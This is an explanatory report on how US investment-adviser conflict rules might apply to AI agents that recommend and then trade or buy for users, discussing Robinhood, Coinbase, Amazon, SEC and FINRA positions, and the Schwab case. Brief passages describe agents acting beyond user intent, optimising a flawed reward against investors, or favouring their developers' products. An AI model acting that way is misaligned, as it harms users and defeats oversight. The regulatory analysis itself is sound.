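# What investment-adviser conflict rules suggest for AI agents that recommend and act

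## What investment advisers, brokers and AI agents do

An AI agent is software built on a language model that answers questions and carries out tasks for a user. Several companies have, since 2025, offered agents that recommend a share or a household product and then place the order, and some of these companies earn more from one choice than from another. Since 1940, United States securities law has addressed similar conflicts of interest among people who give investment advice. Lawyers, regulators and AI researchers disagree about whether the rules for investment advice should extend to AI agents.

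More than one company can be responsible for an AI agent. The developer trains the language model the agent runs on, and the operator offers the agent to users, the people it recommends and acts for. Sometimes one company is both developer and operator. Amazon, which operates its own shopping assistant, runs it partly on its own models and partly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

### Advisers, brokers and publishers

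Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an investment adviser is a person or firm whose business is advising others about securities, such as shares, bonds and funds, for pay. Larger advisers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets, and most smaller ones register with a state. Many charge a yearly percentage of the money they manage. Some have discretionary authority, the power to trade for a client without asking before each trade. Others only recommend trades, and the client decides whether to place the order.

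A broker-dealer is in the business of trading securities for customers or for its own account. It is regulated under a different statute, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Brokers often recommend investments too, and the 1940 Act exempts them if the advice is incidental to their brokerage and they take no special payment for it. Since 2020 the SEC has required brokers to act in the best interest of ordinary customers when they make a recommendation. When customers pick their own shares, the broker has to carry out the order properly but need not consider whether the trade is a good idea.

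Publishers of general advice belong to neither group. A newspaper columnist who likes a share gives every reader the same opinion and knows nothing about any one reader's savings, and the 1940 Act does not cover genuine publications of general and regular circulation. Courts have had to interpret the tests for who must register for decades, partly because one company can advise clients, broker trades and publish general advice.

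Robinhood, a US brokerage app with about 29 million customers, is such a company. Its subsidiary Robinhood Financial is a registered broker-dealer. Another subsidiary, Robinhood Asset Management, manages portfolios as a registered investment adviser. A third, Sherwood Media, publishes financial news. Robinhood's in-app assistant, Cortex, draws on Sherwood's news for its answers, but Robinhood states in the Cortex customer agreement that Sherwood is neither a broker-dealer nor an adviser.

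### Conflicts of interest and fiduciary duty

Suppose a client has $50,000 to invest and an adviser is choosing between two funds that hold much the same shares. Fund A pays the adviser 1 percent of the amount invested, and fund B pays a quarter of 1 percent. The adviser makes $500 from recommending A and $125 from recommending B. The $375 difference creates a conflict of interest, which is an interest that could lead an adviser, knowingly or not, to give advice that is not disinterested.

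Under this definition, an adviser has a conflict whenever the incentive exists, even if the adviser does not act on it. An adviser who recommends fund B still had a conflict, and one who recommends fund A may have had good reasons. A client usually cannot tell from a single recommendation whether the incentive influenced it, so the law does more than punish bad advice after the fact.

Advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for another person's benefit, which the Supreme Court read into the 1940 Act in 1963. It consists of a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires advisers to give competent, suitable advice and monitor it, so an adviser who never compared the costs of the two funds has probably breached it. The duty of loyalty forbids advisers to put their own interests ahead of the client's. An adviser who picked fund A because of the $375 has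 breached this duty, even if they compared the funds carefully. Clients can agree to many conflicts by giving informed consent. This requires disclosure specific enough for them to understand the conflict and decide.

Four families of rules have grown up around these ideas:

- Rules on trading ahead restrict advisers and brokers from trading for themselves on the strength of advice they are about to give or a customer's order they are about to execute.
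- Disclosure rules require them to tell clients about their conflicts.
- Fiduciary duty binds an adviser to the client's interest even where no specific rule covers the situation.
- Waiting periods make a person hold off for a set time before trading, publishing or becoming bound by a decision.

### From request to execution

A human adviser's work usually has visible stages. The client explains what they want, the adviser recommends something, the client agrees, and a broker executes the trade. An AI agent can go through the same stages in seconds, and the user may never see a record of some of them.

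According to Robinhood's support pages, customers can link an outside agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, to the brokerage through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI systems take actions in other companies' software. One sample instruction in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* is to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the commands an agent would need for this. The agent can turn company names into ticker symbols, fetch live prices for up to 20 stocks at a time, and check whether each stock can be traded. The list of companies it chooses is its recommendation, whether or not the user sees it. For each purchase, the agent can then simulate the order, which returns any warnings, before placing the real one. It can also cancel an order that is still open.

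Robinhood lists no command for approval, so whether the agent asks the user between the simulation and the real order depends on the user's earlier instructions. Robinhood warns customers that an agent told to act without approval can place trades they have not confirmed. Cortex, by contrast, fills in an order ticket but goes no further until the customer has reviewed the details and tapped the final button.

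How much the agent decides also depends on the request. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) quotes an example from the company's newer in-app service, "Buy $200 of Ford stock". The user has chosen the share and the amount, so the agent recommends nothing and does little more than place the order. An instruction to buy $100 of a named share whenever it falls 2 percent in a day leaves only the timing to the software. The AI supply chain request hands over the choice of companies as well, so the agent does both the job of an adviser and that of a broker's customer. Conflicts matter most in this last kind of case, because the user has made no choice of their own to check the result against.

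On the company's side, too, there may be no person giving or supervising the advice. At a traditional advisory firm, a person usually gives the advice or designed the portfolio, and a supervisor can ask that person to explain it. Robinhood tells customers that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the third-party agents they connect. Coinbase Advisors, whose product is described below, promises periodic reviews of its language model's output, which is much less oversight than having a person check each piece of advice before the client reads it.

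### Robinhood, Coinbase and Amazon

Robinhood opened Agentic Trading in beta on 27 May 2026. According to Robinhood (2026), the agent could at first trade only shares, and only with money that the customer had moved into a separate account, but it can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's other Robinhood accounts. Customers get a notification after each trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. On the same day, the company launched a virtual credit card for agents. The customer sets the card's spending limit, and the agent needs approval for each purchase only if the customer turns that option on.

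Adoption grew quickly from a small base. The Information reported more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, when Robinhood had 27.7 million customers. A Robinhood vice president said that most people were experimenting and that some used the accounts mainly for research. By late September there were over 150,000 accounts. Roberts wrote that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day, which would be about 200 trades per account. But Robinhood's announcement (2026) gives that figure for how often agents use its tools, which can mean just looking up a price, so the number of trades is presumably far lower.

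That announcement, on 29 September, introduced a second service called Robinhood Agents. Instead of bringing an agent from elsewhere, customers can name one inside the app, choose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and fund the account. By default, customers must approve each trade, but they can turn this requirement off at any time. A planned feature called Loops will let an agent repeat a strategy around the clock. Roberts reported that all customers would have access to the service that week, whereas Robinhood's own post said it was "coming soon" to eligible US customers. The service has since launched. Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, says people can start in the mobile app, but still lists Loops as coming soon. The comparison site Finder adds that agents connected from outside can now trade options and crypto as well as shares, and that trade approvals are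 still rolling out.

Roberts reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice, and that it sees a customer who follows an agent's suggestion as being in much the same position as one who asked the internet or a friend. Robinhood also tells customers on its support pages that all investment decisions are theirs when they use an agent. This position was easier to defend in May, when customers brought their own agents, than it is now that Robinhood selects the models on offer and supplies the agent's default data.

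Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, instead registered as an adviser. On 16 June 2026 it announced Coinbase Advisor for US members of Coinbase One, its paid subscription (PYMNTS, *Coinbase Expands App With AI Investment Adviser and Developer Platform*). Coinbase describes the product as an AI-powered, SEC-registered adviser that can build a portfolio around the customer's goals. According to Coinbase Advisors' *Form CRS* (2026), the short client summary that the SEC requires, the advice covers digital assets, equities and derivatives. The advice is non-discretionary, so the client alone is responsible for making the recommended investments. The firm also accepts in the form that it must "act in your best interest and not put our interest ahead of yours", wording that the SEC prescribes for advisers.

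The company whose agents place trades says it gives no advice, and the company that gives advice leaves the trading to the client. A customer could connect their own agent to carry out an adviser's recommendations, but neither company has taken on an adviser's duties for an agent that both chooses and buys investments.

Amazon's products are the largest working example of agents that choose and buy, though they fall outside securities law because recommending consumer goods does not require registration as an investment adviser. Buy for Me, which Amazon began testing with some US customers in 2025, buys goods from other brands' websites when Amazon does not sell them, using the customer's stored payment details and address. It covered 65,000 products at launch and over half a million by November 2025.

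On 13 May 2026 Amazon merged its shopping chatbot, Rufus, with its voice assistant, Alexa+, to form Alexa for Shopping. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online advertising, customers can set conditions in advance, such as telling the assistant to add a sunscreen to the cart if the price drops to $10 and they have not bought it in the last two months. Modern Retail's *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you* describes a related function that also completes the purchase. The shopper names a price and confirms the details by ticking a box marked "Auto Buy", and the assistant buys the product when it reaches that price. The shopper still approves the purchase, but may do so weeks before it happens.

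By 29 October the assistant could handle more than 100 kinds of shopping task for all US customers (Sood, *Alexa can now manage your Amazon billing complaints, subscription changes, and more*, 2026). A week later, Tate reported in *You'll soon be able to text Alexa to shop on Amazon* (2026) that invited US customers could shop by text message. On 12 November Amazon brought its agentic shopping features to Canada (MobileSyrup, *Amazon brings agentic shopping to Canada*, 2026).

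### Who earns money from an agent's choice

An adviser's conflict usually arises from one or two payments. An AI agent involves more parties and more kinds of income, and the companies disclose a fair amount of this on their own pages.

Robinhood charges no commission on share trades. Instead, it sends customers' orders to market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell, and they pay it a rebate known as payment for order flow. Robinhood's *Stock, ETF, and options order routing* explains that the rebate is a percentage of the spread, the gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest price a seller will take, and that every market maker pays the same rate. The equal rate removes any reason to prefer one market maker to another, but Robinhood still has a reason to prefer more trading. It also earns more on shares with wide spreads, which little-known companies tend to have.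 The same percentage yields ten times as much on a ten-cent spread as on a one-cent spread.

About 61 percent of Robinhood's net revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from transactions ($867 million of $1,424 million), according to TMTPost's *Robinhood Q3营收同比增长12%，加密货币交易收入暴跌55%* (2026). Options brought in $399 million and shares $121 million. An agent that traded often, and in options, would therefore earn Robinhood more. Nothing on these pages suggests that Robinhood has tuned any agent to do so, and researchers have only begun to test whether agents favour the companies behind them. When a customer connects an outside agent, Robinhood has the incentive, but another company built the agent. Robinhood is closer to the agent's design in its in-app service.

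Coinbase's conflict comes from its affiliated companies. Coinbase Advisors charges no fee for its advice, but clients must have a trading account with one of its affiliates. The adviser discloses in its form that those affiliates may earn revenue from the client's trades and share it with the adviser, which gives the adviser an incentive to encourage clients to use their services. A sister company may also earn money from holding the client's digital assets. This is close to the case of fund A and fund B, except that the payment depends on whether and where the client trades, and a recommendation to do nothing brings in the least revenue.

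Amazon earns money from sales and from the advertising around them. Brands can pay for sponsored prompts inside its shopping assistant, and Amazon has charged for these by the click since 25 March 2026. Amazon Ads tells advertisers that customers who ask Alexa+ for product recommendations receive a mix of organic and sponsored options. A newer format, Alexa+ Agentic Ads, lets customers go from an advertisement to a completed purchase without leaving the conversation. Position matters more in an assistant's answers than on a page of search results. PPC Land cites a Workflow Labs analysis that found Rufus narrowed a typical page of 50 results to about five named products.

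Amazon credits Rufus with nearly $12 billion in additional annualized sales during 2025, and has told investors that shoppers who used it were 60 percent more likely to complete a purchase. The 60 percent figure may overstate Rufus's effect, because people who ask about a product are often close to buying it already.

It is less clear whether Amazon earns a commission on purchases from other sites. Intentwise, a company that sells advertising software, cites reporting by Engadget that Amazon took no commission on Buy for Me orders. That information is second-hand and may be out of date. Intentwise also argues that Amazon gains with or without a commission, because brands that sell only through their own sites now have a reason to buy Amazon advertising.

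Companies that run general chatbots have tried both kinds of income. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in ChatGPT in September 2025 and charged merchants a fee on each completed purchase, but removed it on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for some US users, and said that the advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Ownership can also create an interest. Many people ask ChatGPT what to buy, and Forrester notes that Amazon, a very large retailer, agreed in February 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

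Subscriptions and usage charges usually create less of a conflict of interest. Coinbase One members pay the same whatever the adviser recommends. Robinhood's customers can subscribe to extra data for their agents for $5 to $30 a month. They also pay for the model by the token, the unit of text in which developers bill, except for one OpenAI model that is free until the end of 2026. Company executives told Roberts that token charges would be very low for most transactions. But a developer that bills by the token still earns more from an agent that researches at length and trades often than from one that buys an index fund and stops.

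Data is the least visible benefit that companies get from AI agents. An agent connected to Robinhood can read the customer's whole financial position there, and Robinhood says the AI provider's terms govern that information once the provider receives it. Amazon's assistant keeps a profile that can include family members, pets and dietary needs, and uses it in later recommendations. Neither arrangement pays anyone for a particular choice, but each makes the user more valuable to the company that holds the data.

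### Four views on the adviser rules

Views on what the law should do about these interests fall into roughly four groups. Some lawyers and regulators think existing securities law is enough, because a company that gives investment advice through software is still giving investment advice. Others would ban the worst conflicts because they think telling users about them does too little. A third group would place a duty of loyalty on the companies that run AI agents, including shopping agents that don't deal in securities. A fourth group thinks agents are too unlike human advisers for the comparison to hold, and that rules written for people with their own savings and reputations to lose won't address the ways software goes wrong.

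## The case that existing securities law is enough

Lawyers and regulators who hold this view point out that the 1940 Act places duties on a person or firm that advises others for pay, and that its definition of an adviser does not mention how the advice is produced. A firm that once built portfolios on paper, later used a spreadsheet and now uses a language model has owed its clients the same care and loyalty throughout. If AI agents had lighter rules, firms could reduce their obligations by replacing people with software. Heavier rules would give firms a reason to avoid the software, and rules that described today's agents in detail would probably be out of date within a year or two.

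### Responsibility stays with the firm

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, made this argument twice in the first half of 2026. In March, he told a roundtable of financial regulators that the agency's mandate to protect investors is "technology neutral" and that misconduct remains misconduct whatever the medium (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*). He also warned against writing prescriptive requirements for each new technology, but in that passage he was discussing what public companies should tell shareholders about AI and had not mentioned advisers.

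Atkins addressed a topic closer to AI agents in May, a few weeks before Robinhood opened Agentic Trading. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, he said that "firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" and must tell investors how they use those tools. He said the SEC would not dictate which models firms use, because a rule that fixed today's technology as the standard "would age poorly".

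Atkins's historical example was the electronic trading systems of the late 1990s. SEC staff first dealt with them through no-action letters, in which staff tell a company that they will not recommend enforcement if it does what it has described. Several years later the SEC adopted Regulation ATS, which let the systems operate as broker-dealers instead of registering as stock exchanges. The example supports waiting until a market has taken shape better than it supports leaving the rules alone, since Regulation ATS was itself a new rule.

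In the same speech, Atkins proposed further rulemaking for trading on blockchains. His reason was that a single piece of software can execute a trade, manage collateral and settle the transaction within seconds, so it does not fit the separate legal categories of broker, exchange and clearing agency. An agent that picks shares and then buys them similarly combines the roles of adviser and broker. Atkins did not explain why general principles are enough for AI agents but not for blockchain trading.

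Brian Daly directs the SEC's Division of Investment Management, which oversees the rules for advisers. In a January speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Daly (2026) recommended that advisers use AI agents when voting their clients' shares at company meetings. He said that somebody needs to review the agents' output, and that AI done right enhances human judgment without replacing it. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) paraphrased him more broadly, as saying that models which both advise and execute should not replace human judgment, but he did not discuss agents that trade.

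The rest of the speech may be more useful for AI agents than the line about judgment. Many advisers follow the voting recommendations of an outside firm, called a proxy advisor. Daly asked whether an adviser who routinely does this without its own analysis has made the reasonable inquiry into the client's objectives that fiduciary duty calls for, and he answered "maybe." He noted that advisers can override the default but that doing so takes effort. He also conceded that the SEC had contributed to the problem with letters, since withdrawn, indicating that advisers could avoid their own conflicts by outsourcing votes. An adviser who passes on whatever a language model suggests is in a similar position. By Daly's reasoning, that adviser still owes the inquiry, and outsourcing the judgment does not remove the conflict.

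In February Daly addressed the industry's fear of being sued or sanctioned over AI. According to Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026), he said these concerns "should not be insurmountable", since the industry had already learned to handle algorithmic and quantitative models through disclosure and accepted compliance practice. FindKnowDo's *SEC Division Director Proposes AI-Powered Disclosure, Invites Industry Collaboration* adds that Daly listed whether AI models require adviser registration among the problems he considers "solvable". So the official in charge of the adviser rules believes they can accommodate AI, but he regards a basic question about their scope as open.

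The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises US broker-dealers under the SEC's oversight, has also told brokers that existing rules apply to their use of AI agents. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post by Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, describes the kinds of agent that member firms had begun to explore, including one that analyses market conditions, generates a trading strategy and executes it, with varying amounts of human oversight. Ruppert warns that agents may act beyond what the user intended and that a badly designed reward function could lead an agent to optimize for something that harms investors. The post ends with a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements and that existing rules continue to apply.

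*GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, gives a fuller idea of what applying existing rules would involve. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. For AI agents, FINRA suggests that firms consider where a person should review the agent's work, how to track its actions and decisions, and how to restrict what it can do. It also suggests logging prompts and outputs and recording which model version was used. These suggestions are for FINRA's member firms, and model developers generally aren't members.

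### The tests for advisers and brokers

A company can owe an adviser's duties only if it gives advice about securities, does so as a business, and receives compensation. In a 1987 release, SEC staff explained how they interpret each part of this test. Advice includes recommending particular shares or how to divide money between shares and other assets. A company is in the business if it holds itself out as an adviser, charges separately for advice, or gives specific advice on more than rare occasions. Compensation means any economic benefit, even if it comes from someone other than the client, such as a fund manager. It can include a subscription that covers advice along with other services.

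The definition of an investment adviser excludes publishers, and *Lowe v. SEC* is the leading case on the scope of that exclusion. In 1981 the SEC revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory firm because of his convictions for several offences, including taking a client's money. He kept selling investment newsletters to thousands of subscribers, and the SEC sued to stop him. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled for Lowe. It held that his newsletters were genuine publications of general and regular circulation because they offered disinterested commentary to the public on a regular schedule and his dealings with subscribers stayed impersonal. The Court contrasted them with person-to-person advice fitted to a client's circumstances and with promotional material from touts, who recommend a share because they have an interest in it.

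An agent that reads a user's balances and positions before suggesting a trade is very different from Lowe's newsletter, because it answers one person's request and its answer depends on what that person owns. A chatbot that gives everyone the same general explanation of index funds is more like the newsletter. The same product can do both within one conversation, and the more the user tells it, the weaker the publisher's defence becomes.

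A company might also argue that the First Amendment protects its software's output as speech. Three justices in *Lowe* would have decided the case on that ground. An appeals court considered a version of the argument in *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), a case about a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers had advertised it as a system to follow without second-guessing. The court held that they had to register as commodity trading advisors, the futures-market equivalent of investment advisers. It found that this requirement did not violate the First Amendment, because customers used the signals as triggers for trades and not as information to think about. The case arose under commodities law, not securities law, but its reasoning applies even more strongly to an agent that acts on its own recommendations.

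The law defines a broker differently, as anyone in the business of effecting securities transactions for the account of others. Courts consider whether a company takes a commission that depends on the trade, solicits customers, handles their money or securities, and regularly takes part at important points in the transaction. No single factor is decisive, though courts tend to give the commission the most weight. A software company that sends an order to a registered broker at a customer's instruction is not obviously a broker itself, but it would look much more like one if it took a share of the broker's revenue from that order.

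### Who would owe duties for which agent

Among companies that run their own agents, Coinbase Advisors is the easy case, because it has registered and accepts the duties. Robinhood's in-app service is harder, because Robinhood offers the models, supplies the default data and holds the account, but says that hosting agents is not financial advice. Someone who thinks existing law is enough would answer that the test is what a company does, and that an agent which selects shares for a particular customer inside Robinhood's app is recommending them on Robinhood's behalf. If so, the best-interest rule for brokers would apply to each recommendation the customer approves.

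When the customer turns approval off, Robinhood's brokerage could have more trouble relying on the exemption for brokers. The exemption covers only incidental advice, and the SEC said in 2019 that unlimited discretionary authority over an account does not qualify. An agent that chooses and trades around the clock without asking has something close to that authority. Robinhood could reply that the customer wrote the strategy and that another company's model interpreted it. That reply is convincing for an order such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock" but less so for a request to find promising companies in the AI supply chain.

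When a user connects a general chatbot to a brokerage account, the broker supplies only the connection, so the company to examine is the one that offers the chatbot. The chatbot's answers about the user's portfolio are tailored advice, and the company charges by subscription or by token. It is less clear whether the company is in the business of advising on securities, because it sells a general assistant, does not call itself an adviser, and has users who mostly ask about other things. But under the 1987 reading, giving specific advice on more than rare occasions is enough, and a chatbot with many users who trade through it would quickly meet that test. On a plain reading, the company could well be an adviser. It is probably not a broker as long as a registered firm executes the orders and the company's income does not depend on whether they go through.

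**An agent the user runs.** Suppose a programmer downloads an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to run, and connects it to a brokerage account with their own code. The programmer advises nobody else, and the developer is not paid for the advice and does not know it exists. Neither is an investment adviser, and on this view neither should be, since the programmer is like any investor who trades with a homemade spreadsheet.

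In all three cases, the broker must still seek the best terms reasonably available when it executes a trade. Since 2010, SEC rules have also required brokers to check each order against limits on price, size and credit before sending it to an exchange, which catches some of an agent's worst mistakes. These protections do not help a user whose agent chose a poor investment and bought it at a fair price.

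### Automated advisers and the Schwab settlement

Automated advisers, often called robo-advisers, are the best evidence that the adviser rules can govern software. A client answers questions about income, goals and risk tolerance, and an algorithm assigns and rebalances a portfolio, usually with discretionary authority and often without a human adviser. Robo-advisers register under the 1940 Act like other advisers, and since 2002 the SEC has had a registration rule for advisers who deal with clients through an interactive website.

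In February 2017 the staff of the division that Daly now heads published guidance for these firms. They made no new rule. They took the existing duties and explained what each would require of a business run by an algorithm:

- On disclosure, a firm should tell clients that an algorithm manages the account, what it assumes, where its limits lie, and when a person might override it.
- On suitability, the questionnaire should gather enough information to support the advice, and should deal with answers that contradict each other.
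- On compliance, the firm should test the code before using it and monitor it afterwards.

The staff also anticipated the developer's conflict of interest. They said a firm should disclose any outside company's role in building or owning the algorithm, and gave the example of a company that supplies an algorithm at a discount when the algorithm directs clients into products that earn that company a fee. The 2017 guidance would already cover a model developer that offered a registered adviser cheap access to a model that favoured the developer's commercial partners.

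In 2018 the SEC fined Wealthfront, an automated adviser, $250,000. The firm had told clients that it monitored their accounts for wash sales, in which an investor sells a security at a loss, soon buys much the same one again, and so cannot deduct the loss. It did not, and they occurred in at least 31 percent of the accounts in its tax-loss programme. Wealthfront did not profit from the wash sales, but the SEC could act because the firm's software failed to do what the firm had promised.

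The Schwab case, settled in June 2022, did involve a conflict. Charles Schwab advertised its automated service, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, as charging no advisory fee and no hidden fees. Schwab held between 6 percent and nearly 30 percent of each client's portfolio in cash and moved that cash to its affiliated bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid the client.

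A client with $50,000, a tenth of it in cash, would have had $5,000 at the bank. If the bank earned, for illustration, 2 percentage points more than it paid on that cash, it made $100 a year from the client. That equals an advisory fee of 0.2 percent on the whole account, but it never appears on a statement. The client also loses whatever the $5,000 would have earned in shares or bonds.

From 2015 to 2018 Schwab told clients that it set the cash level through a disciplined method meant to produce optimal returns. According to the SEC, Schwab's own analysis showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same amount of risk. Gurbir Grewal, the SEC's enforcement director at the time, said the company actually set the level based on how much money it wanted to make. Three Schwab subsidiaries paid $187 million, about $52 million in profit and interest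 and $135 million as a penalty, without admitting or denying the findings.

The SEC compared what Schwab earned and knew with what it told clients, as it would have done with a human adviser, so the algorithm did not complicate the case. Two features make the case less reassuring as a precedent. First, it was about misleading statements, so Schwab could probably have kept the cash arrangement if it had described it fully and accurately. Second, people at Schwab had set the cash levels and left documents showing why, whereas a language model that has picked up a preference for one company's products in training may leave no such record.

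### Purchases outside securities law

For shopping agents such as Amazon's, the same approach relies on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive practices in almost any consumer business. The definitions of "unfair" and "deceptive" don't depend on the technology used. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

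The FTC has already applied deception law to paid recommendations. LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, told visitors that its rankings were objective and unbiased. The FTC alleged that companies had paid for their positions, and LendEDU settled in 2020 for $350,000. A shopping agent that presented a paid recommendation as its own independent choice could face the same charge. The FTC's endorsement guides also call for clear disclosure of any connection between an endorser and a seller that consumers would not expect and that would affect how much weight they give the endorsement. The 2023 revision extended the definition of an endorser to include something that only appears to be a person, such as a computer-generated influencer. The guides are advisory, so the FTC still has to prove deception in each case.

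Unfairness is the better fit when an agent buys something the user did not want. In 2016 a federal court held Amazon liable for charging parents for in-app purchases their children had made without parental consent. Amazon later agreed to a refund programme covering up to $70 million in charges. A shopping agent that went beyond its instructions would raise a similar question about who authorized the payment.

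However, consumer law requires much less of a seller than an adviser's duties would. A shop does not have to recommend the best product for the customer, and an assistant can still list sponsored options first if it labels them clearly. The FTC also has fewer ways to recover consumers' money. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could no longer do so through the type of lawsuit it had mainly used, which left it with slower and narrower options.

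### The Foster and Sherman letter

Within securities law, the main challenge to this view came from Congress, less than a month after Robinhood's launch. On 23 June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, sent Atkins a letter with 13 questions and asked for answers by 31 July. The letter posted by the Office of Rep. Foster (2026) lists seven names, and the office's press release the next day, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026), adds an eighth, Brittany Pettersen.

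The members worried that neither the broker nor the agent's developer might be held responsible. Brokers disclaim control of the agents that customers connect, and the developers of those agents have "operated largely outside the securities regulatory framework", although their systems make or enable investment decisions for ordinary people. The members asked whether a customer's decision to use a third-party agent reduces any of the broker's obligations, when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether anyone must act in the user's best interest or disclose conflicts. They also asked whether the SEC had required safeguards such as funding limits, trade approval or transaction logs, and whether it needs new powers from Congress. They urged the SEC to revisit the issues behind its withdrawn 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive technology.

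*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a post on a personal blog, found no public reply to the letter as of 13 August. It considers this unsurprising because the signatories are in the minority and cannot compel an answer, and agencies often reply to such letters late or privately. The post also identifies the weak point in Atkins's principle that firms are responsible for the tools they deploy. The principle settles who is responsible when a brokerage builds its own agent, but when the broker provides the account, a developer provides the model and the customer connects the two, it is unclear which of them deployed the tool.

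### What the SEC has said since September

The SEC has since restated the general principle in its examination priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, published on 23 October, which set out what its inspectors will look at in registered firms. *SEC scrutiny pushes advisors to vet AI tools before examiners ask* (Randall, 2026) reports that one priority is whether firms' use of AI is consistent with securities law and with their existing fiduciary, compliance and supervisory duties. The document makes no new rules. *Six Takeaways From the SEC’s 2027 Exam Priorities* (Hunter, 2026) explains that it calls AI "super intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September required federal agencies to use that term. *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) reports that examiners will also look at conflicts arising from fees and at brokers' compliance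 with the best-interest rule.

Inspections seem to change what firms do. Randall cites a 2026 industry survey in which about 72 percent of advisory firms had increased their compliance testing of AI, the largest year-on-year increase for any topic the survey tracked. But examiners inspect only registered firms, which leaves out any developer that has never registered.

The SEC also scheduled a public roundtable on super intelligence and machine-readable data for 9 November. AiSeek's *SEC sets November 9 roundtable on machine-readable data and Super Intelligence* (2026) describes it as a way to gather views before any future action. The SEC's current proposals to change adviser rules deal with other matters, including the custody of crypto assets and performance-based fees. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026) notes that Hester Peirce's resignation,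 effective 2 October, leaves Atkins and Mark Uyeda as the only members of the five-seat commission.

Those who think existing law is enough can fairly reply to Foster and Sherman that the law could cover developers who have not registered, because the three-part test applies to anyone who meets it. Disclaimers do not change this, because both the 1940 Act and the Securities Exchange Act void any contract term in which a customer waives compliance with them. The SEC still brings cases over such terms. Morrison Foerster lists an October settlement with an adviser over conflicts in broker compensation and misleading hedge clauses, which are terms that appear to limit the client's right to sue. The SEC could therefore publish guidance now, as its staff did in 2017, saying when a chatbot connected to a brokerage account is giving investment advice. It would not need Congress to pass something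 like the AI AGENT Act first.

The case that existing law is enough depends on the SEC enforcing it, because users can do little on their own. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that clients cannot sue for damages under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. They can ask a court to cancel the advisory contract and return what they paid for the advice, but for a user of a $20-a-month chatbot, that refund would not cover much of a trading loss. Users could also bring claims under state law or in arbitration, but those claims would raise the same unsettled question of whether the chatbot's company was an adviser. The existing tests probably cover most agents that choose investments and trade for a user, but the SEC has not yet publicly applied them to agents from outside the user's brokerage.

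## The case for removing conflicts by rule

People who would remove conflicts by rule object that Schwab could have kept its cash arrangement just by disclosing it properly. They want the law to ban some payments, or make firms cancel out their influence on advice, even when the client knows about the payments. Disclosure leaves the incentive in place, and experiments suggest that clients often fail to discount biased advice after reading a warning. A general duty of loyalty is usually enforced after the client has lost money, when someone has to show that the firm's interest shaped the advice.

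US law already bans a few incentives outright. Since 2020, brokers have had to eliminate sales contests, quotas and bonuses tied to selling particular securities within a limited period. The question is whether similar bans should cover the goals firms set for their software.

### The SEC's 2023 proposal

The most detailed American attempt at such a rule is the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), a proposal for broker-dealers and investment advisers. The commissioners approved the proposal 3 to 2 on 26 July 2023, according to ICI, the trade association for US investment funds.

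The proposal applied when a firm used a "covered technology" in an "investor interaction", and the SEC defined both terms broadly. A covered technology was any algorithm, model or similar process that optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts or directs investment-related behaviour or outcomes. The SEC's examples included large language models and a spreadsheet that uses past correlations to recommend how to divide money between types of asset. The definition covered technology that a firm licensed from another company as well as technology it had built. The definition excluded a web page that only shows a customer's balance and a chatbot that only resets passwords.

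Investor interactions included giving information, advertising, and trading in a client's account without asking first. An email from a human broker also counted if the broker had taken the recommendation from a model. Back-office work did not count, and the SEC classed routing customers' orders as back-office work. The rule would therefore have covered an app that encouraged customers to trade so that the broker could collect payment for order flow, but not the algorithm that chose which market maker received the order.

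Under the proposal, a firm within this scope first had to look for conflicts. Any use of a covered technology that took the firm's interest into account counted as a conflict, however little weight that interest had. The firm had to test the technology before first using it, before any material change, and periodically afterwards. Reading the formula might be enough for a simple model, but for a complex one the SEC suggested A/B testing, in which a firm runs two versions that differ in one respect and compares the results.

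Next, the firm had to determine whether the conflict put its own interest ahead of investors'. Many conflicts would have passed this test. The SEC gave the example of an adviser whose financial model shows both the client's likely return and the adviser's performance fee. If the recommendation would be as good for the client without the fee in the model, the adviser doesn't have to do anything further under the rule. If the model screens out good investments because the fee is too small, the adviser has put its own interest first.

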